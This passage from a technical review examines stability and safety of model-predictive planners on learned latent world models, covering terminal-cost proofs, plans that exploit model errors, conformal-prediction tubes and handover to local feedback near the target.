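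### Stability with an optimiser in the loop

A designer can often write the stability condition for a PD law as a short inequality in the gains. An MPC planner has no such formula, because it computes its feedback by solving an optimisation problem. Control theorists have nevertheless known for decades how to prove that MPC is stable, and a 2000 survey by David Mayne and colleagues sets out the standard argument.

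The planner minimises the sum of a stage cost ℓ(x, u) over N steps, plus a terminal cost V_f on the state at the end of the plan. Without the terminal cost, a short horizon can leave the plant unstable. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) with ℓ = x² + u² and N = 1, the current x is fixed, so the cost is lowest at u = 0, and x grows by 10% per step. Adding V_f = 1.77 x², where 1.77 is the solution of the Riccati equation, changes the best input to u = −0.70 x. This is the LQR feedback, which shrinks x to 40% of its previous value at each step.

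The theory also requires the plan to end in a terminal set around the target. Inside this set, some local law u = κ(x) must respect all the limits, keep the plant in the set, and satisfy

V_f(next x) ≤ V_f(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x))

The planner never has to apply κ. The proof uses it to build a plan for the next step from the old one: drop the first input, which the plant has just received, and append one input from κ at the end. This plan respects the limits and ends in the terminal set. Dropping the first step saves ℓ(x(t), u(t)), and by the inequality the appended step adds nothing to the total. The new optimum can only be cheaper still, so the optimal cost J obeys

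J(x(t+1)) ≤ J(x(t)) − ℓ(x(t), u(t))

If ℓ is positive away from the target and J is small near it, J is a Lyapunov function.

Suppose the motor in the example can produce at most |u| = 1. The LQR feedback stays within this limit when |x| ≤ 1.42, so that interval can serve as the terminal set. The theorem then covers starting states up to |x| = 6.7 with a horizon of 10 steps and up to 8.7 with 20. No controller can return the state to zero from |x| ≥ 10. The LQR law with its output clipped to |u| ≤ 1 already converges from every start with |x| < 10, so planning gives no stability advantage in this example.

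The proof assumes that the plant moves exactly as the plan predicted. With a learned model, the next encoded state can differ from the prediction by up to some ε. If J changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

J(z(t+1)) ≤ J(z(t)) − ℓ + Lε

and J falls for certain only where ℓ exceeds Lε. Lutkus and colleagues' bound for fixed laws leaves the same kind of residual error. Limits on the state can make matters worse for the planner. The repaired plan may end just outside the terminal set or cross a limit, and the planner may then find no valid plan at all.

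Many latent planners also leave out parts of the construction. LeWorldModel's cost is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoded goal, with no stage cost and no terminal set. Even with a perfect model, the argument then proves at most that J does not rise. Suppose a cart can reach its goal in five steps and the horizon is ten. A plan that drives at once and a plan that waits five steps before driving both have zero cost, so a planner that replans at every step could wait forever.

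The proof holds even if the search is imperfect, as long as each new plan's cost is no higher than that of the old plan with its appended step. A planner can ensure this by including the extended old plan among its candidates. PlaNet instead starts each search from the same standard Gaussian, so it can miss a good plan that it found one step earlier.

Fixed control laws depend on some of the same assumptions as model-predictive control. The inequality for the gains in NewtonianVAE also describes the latent loop, and no analysis of latent states alone can detect a motion that the encoder misses. But a fixed law makes the deployed loop easier to check. Near the target, one matrix determines the loop's stability, and a neural network verifier can bound an encoder followed by a few multiplications much more easily than it can bound 45,000 model evaluations with random samples.

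### Plans that exploit model errors

A planner compares many plans and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. Some of these are good, and others only look good because the model underestimates their cost. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the model's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The lowest estimate is then, on average, 2.9σ below the plan's true cost if there are 300 plans, and 3.8σ below if there are 9,000. The cross-entropy method (CEM) may do worse than this calculation suggests, because each iteration draws new samples around the plans that had the lowest estimates in the previous one.

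Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by executing the planner's current plan in the simulator after every iteration. On a task where an agent must pass through a door in a wall, they used DINO-WM, which in its original form receives images and measured positions. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

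They define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that it solves at some iteration but fails with its final plan. The rate ranged from 0 to 68% across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. The table gives some of these rates, with the final plan's success rate before and after their proposed repair.

| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success | Success with repair |
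|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, two-joint arm | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| LeWorldModel, pushing a block | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| DINO-WM, pushing a block | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |

The model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance. Restricting inputs to the range of the training data raised success on the wall task to 52% but lowered it slightly on the cube task. Most bad plans on the cube task combined ordinary inputs into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

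Tian and colleagues traced the problem in the wall task to the recordings, where the stored positions moved only half as far per input as the images showed. The model therefore underestimated the effect of each input, and the planner chose inputs that were too large. The model's validation loss had looked normal, but retraining on corrected positions reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%.

Their repair leaves the model unchanged. A small network takes two consecutive predicted latent states and estimates the sum of the inputs between them, and the planner penalizes a plan whose inputs have a different sum. Toso and colleagues use a similar network during training to keep unstable modes in the latent state. The repair instead uses its network during planning, which adds at most 3.1% to the computing time. The repair gave no significant benefit for planners with a low adversarial rate.

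The success rates in the table come from executing a single plan to the end, which is a harsher test than normal MPC, where replanning lets the robot recover from a bad plan. In the standard test of the wall task, which stops each search after 10 iterations, CEM succeeded in 88% of trials with its second plan, and the repair raised this only to 89%. On the cube task, the repair still raised success from 70% to 81%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same danger in planners that follow gradients through the model, which can drive it into unfamiliar latent states where its predictions are poor.

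A PD law with hand-chosen gains cannot exploit the model in this way, because it does not use the model. But model error can affect a fixed law if an optimiser computed it from the model. Abuduweili and Liu's 40 unstable controllers, for example, were LQR laws that minimised a cost in a flawed latent model. A planner optimises during operation, when a new situation can expose an error that did not appear in tests.

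### Limits on force and position

The unit mass from the first section, released one metre from its target with Kp = 10 and Kd = 2, overshoots by 35 cm. If there is a wall 10 cm beyond the target, the mass hits it, because the PD law contains no term for the wall. Raising Kd to 6.4 prevents the overshoot for a mass released at rest, but one that starts a metre away and approaches at more than about 3.7 metres per second still overshoots.

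A Lyapunov function can at least identify safe starting states. With the original gains, V = h² + v²/10 never increases, so a mass that starts with V at or below 0.01 never goes more than 10 cm past the target. A mass at rest meets this condition if it starts within 10 cm of the target. A planner can keep a mass that starts one metre away from hitting the wall by including the wall as a constraint and braking early, if its model predicts the motion well enough.

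Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, developed a planner called SLS² that allows for errors in the model. Its encoder receives only images. The latent state s contains the encoding of the current image and its recent changes, which supply the velocity. To find out how wrong the latent dynamics model can be, SLS² uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones:

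1. Apply the model to n transitions that played no part in its training, and record each prediction error e.
2. Use another network to estimate a matrix Σ(s, u), which describes how large errors tend to be in each direction, and compute the score eᵀΣ⁻¹e for each error.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up, as the threshold q. Here T is the number of steps in the plan and δ the acceptable probability of failure.
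4. At each planned step, allow for every error whose score is at most q.

If a new score behaves like the recorded ones, it exceeds q with probability at most δ/T. The probability that at least one score exceeds q over T steps is therefore at most δ. For a 20-step plan with δ = 5%, the method needs at least 399 transitions, because with fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list.

The planner then computes a tube around the planned path that contains every latent state the errors could lead to. It plans feedback along with the path because feedback keeps the tube narrow. In a one-coordinate example where deviations grow by 10% per step and each step adds an error of up to 0.01, the tube has a radius of 0.57 after 20 steps. With feedback that shrinks deviations to 40% of their size at each step, the radius never exceeds 0.017. SLS² is named after system level synthesis, the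 method it uses to optimise the path and the feedback together.

The whole tube must satisfy the constraints. Nath and colleagues train a classifier on images labelled allowed or forbidden. They again use conformal prediction, here to set the classifier's threshold so that it rarely accepts a forbidden image. They also keep the tube inside a region of latent space that contains most of the recorded data.

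Their theorem states that the latent states and inputs stay in their tubes for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that at each step the score of the new error is exchangeable with the recorded scores, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. This is hard to ensure because the planner determines which states the plant visits. For example, if 5% of the recorded transitions have large errors, all of them when the arm moves fast near the edge of the table, a planner that favors such moves will encounter large errors far more than 5% of the time. To make the assumption more plausible, Nath and colleagues recorded runs with varied starts and goals. The restriction to familiar latent states also helps, but neither measure guarantees that the assumption holds.

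The theorem covers a single plan, so the probability of failure can add up over an episode with many plans. It also concerns latent states, so whether the robot itself stays within the limit depends on the classifier, which has its own probability of error. The theorem does not prove that the robot reaches its goal.

In the simulated tests, a two-joint arm had to keep one joint angle within a narrow range, another arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table compares SLS² with two planners, one that has the same constraints but no tubes and one that has no constraints.

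| Task | Planner | Respected the limit | Respected it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | SLS² | 100% | 100% |
| | No tubes | 100% | 97% |
| | No constraints | 0% | 0% |
| Cube | SLS² | 94% | 94% |
| | No tubes | 31% | 28% |
| | No constraints | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | SLS² | 100% | 89% |
| | No tubes | 69% | 61% |
| | No constraints | 54% | 54% |

The tubes made a large difference on the cube and the rope, where planning with the constraint alone often failed. Each SLS² figure comes from 35 trials, so a true rate of 90% could still produce a score of 100%. Planning took 0.36 seconds per step for the arm and the cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope, on a powerful desktop graphics card. Nath and colleagues also used the planner to stretch a real rope with two real arms, working from images, but without tubes or constraints.

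### Planners on latent spaces that defeat a fixed law

Jaques and colleagues found that a proportional law failed on E2C's latent space, but a CEM planner like PlaNet's brought the simulated plants to their goals using the same latent space. That space must therefore have contained the information needed for control, in a form that the proportional law could not use. Jaques et al. call planning "entirely unnecessary" once the latent space is P-controllable. This is fair for these plants, but it leaves open which approach is better when no P-controllable latent space is available.

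*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* contains a more detailed comparison on the simulated cart-pole. The encoder received images and the measured state. CEM replanned at every step with 300 sequences, 10 iterations and a horizon of 10, or 30,000 model evaluations per input. A second planner improved one sequence with 50 gradient steps on the predicted cost. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

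| Image encoder and training | LQR | CEM | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder, one-step prediction, SIGReg | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| New encoder, multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| New encoder, one-step prediction, input reconstruction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pretrained iBOT, one-step prediction | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Pretrained iBOT, multi-step prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained iBOT, multi-step prediction, input reconstruction | 10 | 10 | 0 |
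| Pretrained DINOv2, multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the first two rows, LQR failed because the model's linear approximation at the upright position was poor. The planners instead used the full nonlinear model, whose predicted cost was lowest near the upright position, and corrected their plans with a new observation at every step.

The other rows show that the controllers have no consistent ranking. All three failed with one iBOT model, and with another, LQR balanced the pole in every trial while the gradient planner never did. Planning also worked poorly with the SIGReg models on a simulated walking robot, where a CEM planner moved the robot forward by less than 0.7 metres on average, compared with 9.2 metres for a model trained with input reconstruction and 14.4 metres for the true dynamics. In each case, the planner started its search from the inputs of an already trained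 walking controller.

MPC also failed in some of Abuduweili and Liu's experiments, in which the controllers receive the measured state. They trained a neural network to predict the plant's next state and used it in an MPC controller that linearises the network at every step. All 20 controllers were locally stable on the two single cart-poles, but only 1 of 20 was stable on the double cart-pole and double pendulum, although the network predicted these two plants better than the Koopman models did. In a separate test on the double cart-pole, MPC and LQR with the same fitted linear model each succeeded in 90% of trials. LQR could recover from most of the starting states, so planning had little room to improve on it.

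### Handing over near the target

Planning is most useful far from the target, where the robot may have to swing a pole up or go around an obstacle. Close to the target, a linear law is usually enough, and its stability is easier to check. A hybrid controller uses the planner until the plant enters a terminal set and then switches to local feedback.

The swing-up controller of Abuduweili and Liu works this way. They fit a linear model to recorded transitions near the upright position, compute the LQR feedback from it, and look for an ellipsoid

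xᵀS x ≤ c

that the plant cannot leave under this feedback. The size of c depends on the limits on force and position, on the possible error of the fitted model and on how strongly the plant's dynamics curve. If the bounds on error and curvature are correct, the theorem guarantees that the plant respects the limits at every time step after it enters the ellipsoid. It does not guarantee that the planner gets it there safely.

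In the experiments, the researchers estimated the curvature from data, so the ellipsoids were not strictly certified, but all 6,982 runs that entered one converged without breaking a limit. When the local law was LQR feedback on the measured state, 99% of the swing-ups succeeded, compared with 88% for LQR feedback on the lifted latent state. The two laws have the same gain at the target, but they can give different inputs further out, where the handover takes place.

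A controller that uses a camera has to determine from an encoded state whether the plant is inside the terminal set. Consider again the plant x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t), with an input limit of 1 and a terminal set of |x| ≤ 1.42, and suppose the encoder's error never exceeds 0.1. The feedback now acts on a value whose magnitude may be 0.1 too large, so the plant must stay within |x| ≤ 1.32 to respect the input limit. The controller should therefore switch to this feedback only when the encoded value is at most 1.22 in magnitude, which ensures that the plant is inside the smaller set. The plant then stays in that set and ends up within 0.12 of the target.
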